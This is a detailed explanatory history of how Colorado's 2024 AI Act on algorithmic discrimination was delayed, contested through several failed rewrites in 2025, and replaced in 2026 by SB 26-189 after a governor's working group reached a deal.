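# How Colorado passed SB 26-189, the 2026 law that replaced its AI Act

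## What did Colorado's 2024 AI law require, and why did its backers reopen it?

SB 26-189 is a Colorado law about software that organizations use in making important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, lend to, or rent an apartment to. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. Its requirements take effect on January 1, 2027, and most of them concern disclosure, so that people learn when such software has contributed to a decision about them.

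SB 26-189 replaced a more demanding law, SB 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act. Governor Polis signed the earlier law on May 17, 2024, and it was the first broad attempt by an American state to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence. Four weeks later, Polis, the attorney general and the bill's chief sponsor publicly promised to rewrite it, and Colorado never enforced it.

### What the 2024 law required

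Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) centered its duties on "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" or were a "substantial factor" in one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected whether a person got something, or its cost or terms, in any of eight fields: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A substantial factor had to come from an AI system, assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome. The law could therefore cover a system that produced a score a manager consulted before turning down an applicant, even though the manager made the final decision.

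The 2024 law did not cover systems meant for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded a list of everyday technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters, unless someone used them to make or substantially shape a consequential decision.

The 2024 law targeted "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of an AI system, on grounds such as race, sex, age, disability or limited English. It made exceptions for companies testing their own systems for bias and for using a system to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

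Suppose a Denver retailer buys a program that ranks job applicants. The firm that built the program is the developer, and the retailer, which uses it on real people, is the deployer. The 2024 law required both to use "reasonable care" to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is a flexible legal standard that means roughly what a sensible business would do in the same position. The law made this standard more concrete by requiring specific tasks of each company. If a company completed them and followed any rules the attorney general added, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

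For the developer, that meant giving the retailer documents that described the program's intended uses, known misuses and limitations, summarized the data behind it, and explained how the developer had tested it for discrimination and how a person should monitor it. The developer also had to publish a statement on its website about the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks.

The retailer, as the deployer, had a longer list of duties. It needed a risk-management program, a written policy that named the processes and staff for finding and reducing discrimination risks. The benchmark for that policy was a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The retailer also had to complete an impact assessment, a documented review of the AI program's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. It had to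 repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the AI program.

Then came the duties toward the applicant. Before the decision, the retailer had to tell her that a high-risk system would play a part in it, and describe the system in plain language. If she did not get the job, the retailer owed her:

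- the principal reasons, including how far and in what way the system had contributed, and what data it had processed and from where;
- a chance to correct wrong personal data;
- a chance to appeal, with review by a human if technically feasible.

If the retailer discovered that the program had discriminated, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general. The developer had a similar deadline and also had to warn its other known customers.

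The law exempted some small deployers from the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement. To qualify, a business had to have fewer than 50 full-time employees, use the system as the developer intended, not train it on its own data, and pass on to consumers any comparable assessment from the developer. It still had to use reasonable care, give notices and offer appeals. Small developers had no such exemption. Insurers and banks already under comparable rules counted as compliant.

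Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Individuals such as rejected applicants could not sue under it, but they kept their rights under existing discrimination law. A company had a defense if it found and fixed a violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

### How a bill moves, and how this one did

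Colorado's legislature, the General Assembly, has 35 senators and 65 representatives and meets for 120 days starting in January, according to its overview for visitors. A new bill goes first to a committee on its subject, which can amend it, reject it or send it on. A bill that would cost the state money normally goes to the Appropriations Committee as well. At second reading, the whole chamber debates and amends the text. Third reading is the chamber's final vote, and the clerks record how each member voted.

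Julie Pelegrin writes on LegiSource, a site by the legislature's legal staff, that a bill needs 33 votes in the House and 18 in the Senate before it goes to the governor. These are majorities of all elected members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Second and third reading must fall on different days, so a bill needs at least three days to pass both chambers. The second chamber repeats the sequence. If it changes the text, the bill returns to the first chamber, which can agree to the amendments and pass the bill again. The governor may then sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature.

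Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 in four weeks. According to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the bill was introduced in the Senate on April 10, 2024, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 3 to 2 on April 24. It did not go to the Appropriations Committee. The Senate postponed second reading three times, held it on May 2 and passed the bill the next day, 23 to 11. The House took it up at once, amended it in committee and on the floor, and passed it 41 to 22 on May 8, the last day of the session. Within hours, the Senate accepted the House amendments and passed the bill again, 28 to 7.

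Lawmakers replaced the law in the 2026 session, which ended on May 13 under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Joint Resolution 26-026* (2026). Democrats held the Senate 23 to 12 and the House 43 to 22, according to the Colorado Broadcasters Association's *2026 Colorado Legislative Session Recap* (2026). They also held the governor's office, and the most important arguments were among Democrats.

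### What Rodriguez, Polis and Weiser wanted

Robert Rodriguez of Denver, the Senate majority leader, wrote the 2024 bill, and Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel carried it in the House. Rodriguez summarized its purpose as "accountability, assessments, and disclosures" (Colorado Politics, *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law*, 2024). He argued that bias already existed in systems for housing, bank loans and job applications, that Congress had done nothing, and that the technology would become harder to untangle with each year of delay.

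Rodriguez and a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, had drafted matching bills as a model for other states or the federal government, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor said he would veto his state's version. Polis's administration was meanwhile urging Rodriguez to settle for a task force. Rodriguez pressed on, telling the Senate that he had already narrowed the bill from a much broader range of technologies.

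Polis had founded internet companies in the late 1990s before he entered politics, and he worried mainly about the state's technology industry. He signed the bill "with reservations", which he explained in a letter to lawmakers. His most far-reaching reservation concerned intent. He wrote that discrimination laws generally target deliberate conduct, whereas this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent" (quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, 2024). He asked the legislature to reconsider. His description of the law was fair, since it covered unequal impact as well as unequal treatment, though the definition limited both to what was "unlawful".

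Polis also thought the compliance regime was complex and the exceptions for small deployers were narrow, and he feared a patchwork of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, noted that he called for federal regulation that would preempt state laws. He still signed the bill, and The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he told reporters the 2026 start date left "ample time" for improvements.

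Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the law, nearly reversed his position on it. While the bill was before the legislature, his office testified that it had too few guardrails, according to The Sum & Substance. A year later, Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, told a Senate committee that the 2024 bill had gone through too quickly, that developers should be responsible for impact assessments, and that startups should be exempt. He suggested that deployers might begin by simply disclosing that they used AI in consequential decisions, which is close to what the legislature adopted in 2026. He also objected on his own department's behalf, saying that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge."

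Weiser and Polis agreed about the statute more than about who should regulate. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Polis supported it and Weiser was among the 40 attorneys general who opposed it, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) records. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, favors state regulation.)

### The letter of June 13, 2024

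Industry groups began asking for a veto before the House voted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Polis on May 7 that lawmakers had rushed the bill without studying where existing law fell short. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, objected that the definition of AI could cover all software and that people could appeal any decision they disliked, whether or not they suspected discrimination. The association was right about appeals. A week after Polis signed the bill, a coalition of trade groups called it "not ready for implementation" in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024).

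Another letter in early June, from about 200 technology executives and investors, seems to have moved the officials to reverse course. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the signers included the venture capitalists Brad Feld and David Cohen, who had founded the startup program Techstars with Polis. Another signer, the telecom founder Dan Caruso, said he had learned of the bill only after it became law, when confused investors began calling him. He feared that a grocery store with AI in its cash registers would face new reporting duties. His example is weak, because ringing up groceries is not a consequential decision under the law. At most, the store might have had to tell shoppers that they were dealing with an AI system, which was a separate and much lighter duty.

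Eli Wood, who runs a small Colorado software company, had a stronger objection. Firms like his build on open-source models from large companies, and he worried about being held responsible for bias already in those models. The 2024 law counted anyone, including a small firm, as a developer if they substantially modified an AI system in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination.

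On June 13 Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez replied with an open letter "to innovators, consumers, and all those interested in the AI space". They stood by the goal of preventing discrimination, but conceded that a broad definition of AI, together with "proactive disclosure requirements", could impose prohibitive costs on local businesses. They promised to revise the law before it took effect and listed the changes they had in mind.

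The mildest was to narrow the definition to the "most high-risk" systems and align it with federal measures and the laws of other states with large technology sectors. Most of the duties in SB 24-205 already applied only to high-risk systems, so this might have required only small changes.

The backers' promise to focus the law on developers, and away from smaller companies that use someone else's software, was a more fundamental change. The law required the companies using the software, called deployers, to run risk programs, complete yearly assessments, send notices and handle appeals. Exempting even the smaller deployers would have stopped much of the law from applying in everyday cases, because deployers are the ones who deal directly with applicants and tenants.

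The proposed move from proactive disclosure to "traditional" enforcement, with the attorney general investigating after the fact, was an even more fundamental change. The 2024 law required companies to look for discrimination before and during use, record what they found and report it without waiting for a complaint. Someone turned down by a biased ranking program may never suspect bias, so an investigator who waits for complaints may never hear of the case.

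The three said their fourth change would clarify that the consumer's right of appeal meant an appeal to the attorney general. Nothing in the statute supports that reading. It required the deployer to offer the appeal, with human review where feasible, to the person the decision went against. An appeal to the attorney general about suspected discrimination is a different right, and much less useful to someone who wants a loan application reconsidered.

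They also said they were open to delaying the law so that it could match rules in other states. They did not propose dropping the duty of reasonable care or address Polis's complaint about intent.

The letter had no legal force, and the legislature was not due back until January 2025. It was still a remarkable statement of direction, because it came 27 days after the law was signed and Rodriguez, the law's sponsor, had signed the letter. Only nine days before the letter, he had praised the law as a significant step forward in Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a press release from Rutinel's campaign. He did not respond to The Colorado Sun's request for comment, and his reasons for signing the letter remain less clear than the other two men's.

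Neither side was satisfied. The Consumer Technology Association, a national industry group, said it looked forward to working on a repeal. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, said the changes would "completely neuter the law" and objected that the three had announced them before a task force with labor and consumer members had met. Scherer had also criticized the law itself, calling its enforcement provisions very weak and tracing its origins to model legislation by Workday, a human-resources software company. Workday said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado.

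SB 24-205 took effect the day Polis signed it, but companies had until February 1, 2026 to comply. After attempts to amend the law failed in 2025, lawmakers moved the deadline to June 30, 2026, in a special-session bill that Polis signed on August 28 of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What's Ahead* (2025). He signed the replacement, SB 26-189, about six weeks before the new deadline.

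## Why did the 2025 attempts to rewrite the law fail?

Lawmakers tried three times in 2025 to change SB 24-205 before companies had to comply with it. They used a bill in the regular session, an amendment on the session's next-to-last night, and another bill in an August special session. Only the August bill passed, and by then it just postponed the law. A task force had already spent five months on the same questions.

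### The task force

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) created the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force by statute to replace an earlier task force on facial recognition. Rodriguez chaired it and Titone was vice chair. The other two lawmakers among its 26 members were Republicans, Senator Mark Baisley and Representative Ron Weinberg. The rest included the heads of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado Technology Association, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO (the state's labor federation), technology executives, a law professor, and advocates from Consumer Reports and the American Civil Liberties Union. Many of them testified for or against the bills that followed.

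The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force met six times between August 29, 2024, and January 31, 2025. It released its report on February 3, according to Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025). The task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted proposed changes into four groups by how hard it would be to agree on them.

The group with "apparent consensus" contained "a handful of relatively minor" changes, and the report listed none of them. On the issues in the next group, members agreed that there was a problem but not on how to fix it. These included the definition of a consequential decision, the lists of exempt technologies, the documents developers owed deployers, and the timing of impact assessments.

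Other changes depended on each other. Members might agree on a new definition of algorithmic discrimination, for instance, only after settling what companies had to do to prevent it. Some might accept fewer reports to the attorney general if consumers got better notices.

On the last group the task force could make no substantive recommendation at all:

- the definition of "substantial factor", which helped decide how much software the law covered;
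- the duty of care, including whether to keep one;
- the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees;
- a right to cure, meaning a chance to fix a violation before the attorney general acts;
- the protection of trade secrets;
- the consumer's right to appeal;
- the scope of the attorney general's rules, and possibly the law's start date.

In its report, the task force was hopeful about "many issues", but this list covers most of what a company would want to know about the law: whether it applied, what it required, and what would happen after a mistake. The task force recommended that talks continue.

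### SB 25-318

Those talks produced a bill on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. Rodriguez and Titone sponsored it. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) kept the 2024 law's framework but removed both its central duty of reasonable care and companies' duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It also redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law.

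The bill also narrowed the deployer's duties to run risk programs, complete impact assessments and offer appeals. These would apply only if a system made the decision "without meaningful human involvement". A deployer could avoid them if a manager seriously considered the system's output and had the authority to change the outcome. The threshold for the small-business exemption would rise from 50 employees to 500, then fall to 250 in 2028 and 100 in 2029. Developers that released their models openly could avoid liability if they did not promote them for consequential decisions, and young startups would have to provide less documentation.

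In return, consumers would get fuller notices. A deployer would have to name the product and its developer, say which of a person's traits the system evaluated, and explain why those traits mattered to the decision. A deployer that could not give accurate notices would not be allowed to use the system. Impact assessments would also have to cover disability access, labor law and privacy.

The job applicant turned down by the Denver retailer would have gained little from this. The bill allowed no appeal of a "competitive decision", such as one about a job that someone else had already taken. Through March 2027, it would also have exempted employers of any size from all the deployer duties if they used a system only to recruit outside candidates and met certain conditions. The exemption would then have narrowed in steps, until by April 2030 it covered only employers with fewer than 15 workers.

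Most of the remaining duties would have started on January 1, 2027, along with the attorney general's power to enforce them. But companies would have had to start giving consumers notices on May 1, 2026, eight months before anyone could enforce that requirement.

Industry groups had asked for many of these changes but still criticized the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025), the record of the only hearing, lists the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce as opposed. The technology group TechNet and the Colorado Bankers Association wanted amendments. The AFL-CIO was neutral.

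One complaint was that the bill was rushed. Seth Sternberg, who ran the technology firm Honor and had served on the task force, told The Colorado Sun that it was "a last minute, poorly executed patch". He had a point, since Rodriguez handed the committee a replacement for the entire text minutes before the first witnesses spoke.

Jenifer Waller of the bankers' association objected that banks would have to notify customers whenever they blocked a card payment for suspected fraud. The text gave her claim some support, because it counted banking transactions among the services that a consequential decision could concern. It also exempted anti-fraud tools only if they did not make or substantially shape such a decision. But a bank could have argued that one declined payment did not have the "material legal or similarly significant effect" the law required.

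Weiser called the bill "inadequate" in written testimony and recommended a one-year delay if lawmakers could not fix it in the days remaining. Kjersten Forseth, the AFL-CIO's lobbyist, blamed the technology companies. She told the committee that industry had received 90% of what it wanted and that the companies could not agree among themselves on how they should be regulated.

Rodriguez came to the hearing offering a short delay, from February 1 to April 14, 2026. Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, asked for a delay until the end of 2026. Rodriguez asked her whether the bill was at least an improvement. She said her board had considered that question, and that the association would have sought amendments instead of opposing the bill if the board had thought it was better.

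On May 5, 2025, less than an hour after introducing the bill to the committee, Rodriguez moved to postpone it indefinitely, which in Colorado kills a bill. The committee agreed, 5 to 2. Rodriguez said afterwards that he had made a good-faith effort at balance and that "both sides were not happy with the bill." He also had less to lose than his critics if the bill died, because the stronger law he had passed in 2024 would then take effect on February 1 as written.

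### The letter and the last-night amendment

The bill's failure appeared to surprise Polis. The Denver Gazette (2025) reported that hours later he sent lawmakers a letter, which five other Democrats also signed: Weiser, three members of Colorado's delegation in Congress (Senator Michael Bennet and Representatives Brittany Pettersen and Joe Neguse) and Mike Johnston, the mayor of Denver. They asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027 so that consumer advocates, businesses and other states could work on a "balanced, future-ready framework". Rodriguez, who had signed the June 2024 letter, did not sign this one.

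A new bill could no longer clear both chambers before the session ended on Wednesday, May 7, so supporters of a delay looked for one already moving through the legislature. They chose SB 25-322, a measure on how the attorney general handles requests for evidence in lawsuits, which the Senate had passed 35 to 0 on Tuesday, May 6.

At about 10:30 that night, Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, moved to add a delay until January 2027, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025), a reprinted Denver Post story, also names Lindstedt. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) credits the amendment to Representative Shannon Bird,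 who supported it and was the House sponsor of SB 25-322. The House had to approve the bill on second reading by midnight to leave the last day for the final votes.

Titone opposed her own party's leaders on this and proposed a shorter delay, to April 14, 2026, but her proposal failed. After an hour of debate, the House approved the amended bill on a voice vote. It still had to adopt a formal report of its actions, which members could try to amend. House Majority Leader Monica Duran moved to cut off those amendments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025) records that her motion failed, 30 to 34. The House voted down two amendments to the report, and Titone was still discussing a third as midnight approached. The leaders ended the debate at 11:59, and SB 25-322 and the delay both died.

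Speaker Julie McCluskie said the next day that sitting past midnight could have ended the session early and killed more than a dozen other bills.

Titone had argued that companies had already had plenty of time to prepare. She told the House that if lawmakers kept giving them more, "they're going to try to repeal the law". Lawmakers delayed the law once more, then repealed it a year after she spoke.

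### The special session and its four bills

On August 6, Polis called lawmakers back for a special session because federal tax cuts had left the state with a projected deficit of $783 million. Lawmakers in a special session may act only on subjects the governor names. Polis's order, reproduced in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), added the AI law to the budget items on the ground that it also cost money. He estimated that complying with SB 24-205 would cost state agencies nearly $5 million a year. He asked lawmakers to make the law simpler and cheaper and to consider giving companies more time.

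Rodriguez thought the subject didn't belong in a special session. Some advocates opposed any delay. A letter quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said technology and venture-capital groups had "moved the goalposts" and that a delay would reward them. Businesses were also divided. Loren Furman, who led the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, told IAPP that the issue was one of the hardest her organization had worked on.

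When the session opened on August 21, lawmakers had four AI bills. Two of them, both from Republicans who had served on the task force, failed that day:

- **SB 25B-008**, by Baisley, would have repealed the 2024 law and affirmed that existing consumer protections applied whatever technology a company used. A Senate committee rejected it, 3 to 2, as the Colorado General Assembly recorded.
- **HB 25B-1009**, by Weinberg, would have limited the law to decisions about employment or public safety, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). It also proposed a start date of August 1, 2027. Weinberg himself asked the committee to kill it, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB25B-1009* (2025) notes.

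The other two bills had a real chance of passing. Lindstedt and Representative Michael Carter, both Democrats, sponsored HB 25B-1008 with Senators Judy Amabile, a Democrat, and Lisa Frizell, a Republican. The bill had industry support and, like Baisley's, relied on existing law, but it specified that the attorney general could sue developers and deployers whose use of AI violated the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. It would also have let individuals file complaints against developers under the state's anti-discrimination law, Kiowa County Press reported.

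Rodriguez's own bill was SB 25B-004, with Titone and Representative Jennifer Bacon as House sponsors. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) discarded the entire 2024 framework, including reasonable care, risk programs and the deployer's impact assessments. It would have required a deployer to tell people beforehand that an algorithmic system would help decide their case and, within 30 days of using the system, to list up to 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced the result. It would also have let people see the data about them and correct errors.

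The bill changed some groups' positions. At its hearing on August 21, the AFL-CIO, neutral in May, testified in support, along with AARP, the ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports and disability groups, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). The Colorado Technology Association moved from opposing to seeking amendments, and the governor's technology office also asked for amendments. The bankers were neutral, and the committee added exclusions for routine account transactions and banks' anti-fraud tools, which addressed Waller's complaint in May. The committee advanced the bill on a 4 to 3 party-line vote.

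### Joint and several liability

Although the bill dropped many of the old duties, consumer groups supported it, partly because it added a rule making the developer and the deployer "jointly and severally liable" for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system facilitated.

Suppose the Denver applicant sues for discrimination and wins $100,000, and the court finds the retailer 80% at fault and the developer 20%. Colorado normally divides damages by fault, so the developer would owe her $20,000. If the retailer had gone bankrupt, she would not get the other $80,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $100,000 from either company, and the one that paid would have to try to recover the other's share.

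SB 25B-004 went further than this example suggests. Nobody had to show that the developer was at fault. To avoid liability, the developer had to prove that the violation resulted from the deployer's misuse and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent that misuse. The developer also had to prove that it either could not have foreseen the misuse or had specifically prohibited it. The rule covered violations of any law, not only discrimination law.

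Developers therefore had reason to fear paying damages for their customers' decisions. A company might sell the same ranking program to hundreds of employers and know little about how each one used it. It was also likely to be richer than the employer, which made it a more attractive defendant. Contracts could shift some of the cost back to customers, but only if those customers could pay.

Deployers had the opposite worry. The retailer could not inspect the program it had bought but might have to pay in full for a bias the developer had built in. The bill gave deployers no defense like the developer's. Discrimination law already made them liable for their own hiring decisions, but if a small firm was sued alongside a distant software company, it could be easier for the plaintiff to collect from the small firm.

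Consumer groups saw the rule as a way to help applicants, who rarely know whether a biased result came from the software or from the way the employer used it, and each company can blame the other. If both are liable for the full damages, an applicant can be paid without first working out which one caused the bias. The companies also have a reason to check each other's work, which mattered more once the bill had removed the duty to look for discrimination in advance. SB 25B-004 created no private right of action, so the rule would have operated mainly through lawsuits that other laws already allowed.

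### The deal that did not last until noon

By Sunday, August 24, top Democrats were telling colleagues that they had the framework of an agreement among consumer advocates, unions and part of the technology industry. Representative Javier Mabrey and several lobbyists confirmed the framework to The Colorado Sun that night, but Rodriguez said there was no deal yet, only discussion.

The Colorado Sun reported that the compromise began to collapse on Monday morning, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be when their technology led to discrimination. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* adds that he withdrew a liability amendment to try to save the compromise, but too late. Some form of the liability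 rule had been in the bill from the start, so the idea itself had not surprised the companies. Titone blamed them for demanding too much influence over the drafting.

The special session could not end until lawmakers had settled the AI question. That afternoon Rodriguez gave up on the rewrite and replaced all of it with a new start date for the law, June 30, 2026. The Senate adopted his amendment unanimously, according to *Colorado Special Session Sends First Set of Bills to Governor* (Wilson, 2025). He may have chosen that date partly because it was the latest the bill's title allowed. The title described "measures effective no later than June 30, 2026".

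Titone took her name off the bill in protest. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported that progressive House Democrats complained that large technology companies had used their money to buy time. Lindstedt was pleased and told colleagues they needed a full session to get the law right, according to Kiowa County Press. His own bill, which he had also cut to a delay, expired in the House on August 26, as the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025) confirms.

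The House briefly favored delaying the law until October 1, 2026, then accepted the Senate's date of June 30 and passed SB 25B-004 by 48 to 14 on August 26, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). The six-day session ended the same day. The final text in the Colorado General Assembly's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* still carries the title and summary of the abandoned rewrite, so readers can easily mistake it for a new transparency law. Its substantive sections only change the 2024 law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and leave every duty in that law unchanged.

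All three attempts were rushed, and each time the technology industry's main groups preferred a long delay to the rewrite on offer, but the attempts failed for different reasons. In May the industry rejected a bill that trimmed the 2024 law, and Rodriguez would not grant the longer delay it wanted. The next night a delay had enough votes to pass, but Titone stalled until time ran out. In August, labor and consumer groups accepted a bill built mainly on disclosure, but the deal failed over liability, meaning who should pay when a system helped someone break the law. Both of Rodriguez's rewrites had dropped the duty of reasonable care, which the task force had been unable to resolve, and by the end of the summer liability was the hardest question left.

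## How did the governor's working group reach a deal?

In a letter dated October 13, 2025, seven weeks after the special session, Polis gave the job of rewriting SB 24-205 to a new Colorado AI Policy Working Group. The group included no legislators and met in private. On March 17, 2026, Polis announced that it had agreed on a replacement draft, which became the basis of SB 26-189. Many news reports call the group a task force, but it was separate from the public body that Rodriguez had chaired.

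### Who was in the room

Polis's letter asked for "evidence-based policy solutions" that would reduce bias, avoid ambiguity and help the economy grow, according to The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025). He told members to study what other states, including California, had done and to stay in line with national standards. "Colorado should not go it alone," he wrote. He expected enforcement to be a major issue and asked them to consider it alongside any duties they gave developers and deployers. Much of this repeated concerns he had raised when he signed the 2024 law.

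The members came from three broad camps: AI developers, companies and public agencies that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups that wanted tighter rules. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* counts 18 members, as does Woodruff's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026). The Gazette counts 19, plus two who could not vote. By every account, nobody voted no.

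The working group's members included Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Adam Burrows, co-founder of the Denver venture capital firm Range Ventures. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado and Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, a Colorado nonprofit, represented consumers. Roger Gose, technology director for the Garfield County school district, represented school executives. The Colorado Technology Association also took part. Only five members, including Furman, had served on the 26-member task force of 2024–25.

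Lobbyists were excluded along with lawmakers, and a professional facilitator ran the talks. Furman told the Gazette that she had suggested a facilitator a year earlier. The Chamber, one of the main parties to the dispute, had also helped shape the group. In August 2025 it proposed a new working group under a mediator. The Post noted that Polis's format was similar, while Woodruff writes that Polis convened the group on the Chamber's recommendation.

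Polis presented the absence of elected officials as a way to leave the work to the people who knew the subject best. Titone gave a more practical reason in StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law*, saying legislators were left out "by design because of open meeting laws". Their presence could have forced the group to open its meetings to the public.

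Furman called the schedule "aggressive" and said she would support delaying the law again if the talks failed.

### What each side gave up

Business and technology groups often disagreed with civil-rights and labor groups, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Burrows and Sam Gilman, also of the Community Economic Defense Project, carried proposals between the two sides. "We were pretty skeptical at the beginning because people were so divided," Burrows said in The Denver Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026). He said liability and enforcement, the two largest disputes, took hundreds of hours.

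Both camps had reasons to settle. If the talks failed and lawmakers did nothing, the 2024 law would take effect on June 30 as written. Burrows said the law would have affected all of the dozens of companies his firm works with.

Consumer advocates faced pressure from outside the working group. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for limiting federal funds to states with heavy AI regulation and challenging some of their laws in court, Marr (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite*. In February, the data-analysis company Palantir announced it was moving its headquarters from Denver to Miami, and critics of the 2024 law blamed it for the move. Advocates who held out for more risked ending up with no state law at all, though it is unclear how much this risk influenced them.

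Labor and consumer groups had also made their largest concession before the talks began. In August, they had supported a bill that dropped the 2024 law's main preventive duties, expecting joint and several liability in return. The working group mostly confirmed that concession. Burrows called the end of the old compliance and reporting requirements a "huge win" for businesses and consumers.

This time they did not get it. The March draft divided responsibility according to each company's fault, which a court would judge case by case. If the Denver retailer went bankrupt, the applicant could collect only the developer's share of her damages.

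The draft gave developers further protection, as they would not be at fault if a customer used a system in a way they had not intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. It also left contracts between developers and deployers enforceable, so a large developer could still press a small customer to bear more of the cost. Deployers, in turn, would no longer risk paying for bias that a developer had built in.

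The advocates got a clear statement that developers, as well as deployers, are responsible for their own part in discrimination. This mattered because discrimination law has mostly concerned employers, landlords and lenders. Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO later welcomed it as "a path to hold developers accountable" in The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

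The draft left enforcement entirely to the attorney general and created no new private right of action, which particularly pleased Furman. The advocates failed to win a right for individuals to sue under the law, but neither the 2024 law nor the August bill had included one.

The right to cure was a bigger concession. Under the draft, the attorney general would have to notify a company of an alleged violation and wait 90 days. If the company fixed the problem in that time, he could not seek civil penalties for it but could still ask a court to prevent future violations, according to Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026). The 2024 law had offered a defense to companies that found and fixed their own violations, and the draft extended a similar benefit to companies that did nothing until the attorney general notified them.

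The dispute over appeals was partly about staffing. Some companies and educational institutions had warned that unlimited appeals would take up most of their employees' time. The 2024 law required human review of an appeal if it was "technically feasible", and having a person reread a job application nearly always is. The draft required review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which would let an employer with thousands of applicants argue that reviewing appeals cost too much. Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* pointed out that the wording did not guarantee anyone a review.

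The advocates did keep a right to an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision and a right to correct wrong personal data. The explanation would be less detailed than the one they had supported in August. People could find out which types of personal data had affected the decision, but they would not get a list of the most influential personal characteristics.

The draft also changed definitions in business's favor. To be covered, a system's output had to "materially influence" the decision, which Mayer Brown considered a stricter test than the 2024 law's "substantial factor". The output had to be more than a minor factor and affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The Denver retailer's ranking program would probably still have been covered. The draft removed decisions about legal services from the list of consequential decisions.

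Late in the talks, members were still debating whether to exempt hospitals and insurers entirely. Their draft still covered insurance decisions, naming underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims. It also still covered health care services, but it widened an exemption tied to HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. That exemption would cover most of what health care organizations did with AI, provided that they gave general notice of it, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act*.

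Schools got a smaller accommodation. Gose said small and medium-sized districts had neither the money nor the staff to comply with the 2024 law. The draft let them rely, where appropriate, on procedures they already followed under FERPA, the federal law on student records, instead of building a separate process for parents. Lenders could similarly combine the new notice with the notices federal credit law already required.

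### What "unanimous" meant

The group postponed its final vote several times. Coltrain and Klamann report in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that talks on some points ran into the night of Monday, March 16, and that Furman suggested another delay. On March 17, Polis announced a "unanimous agreement".

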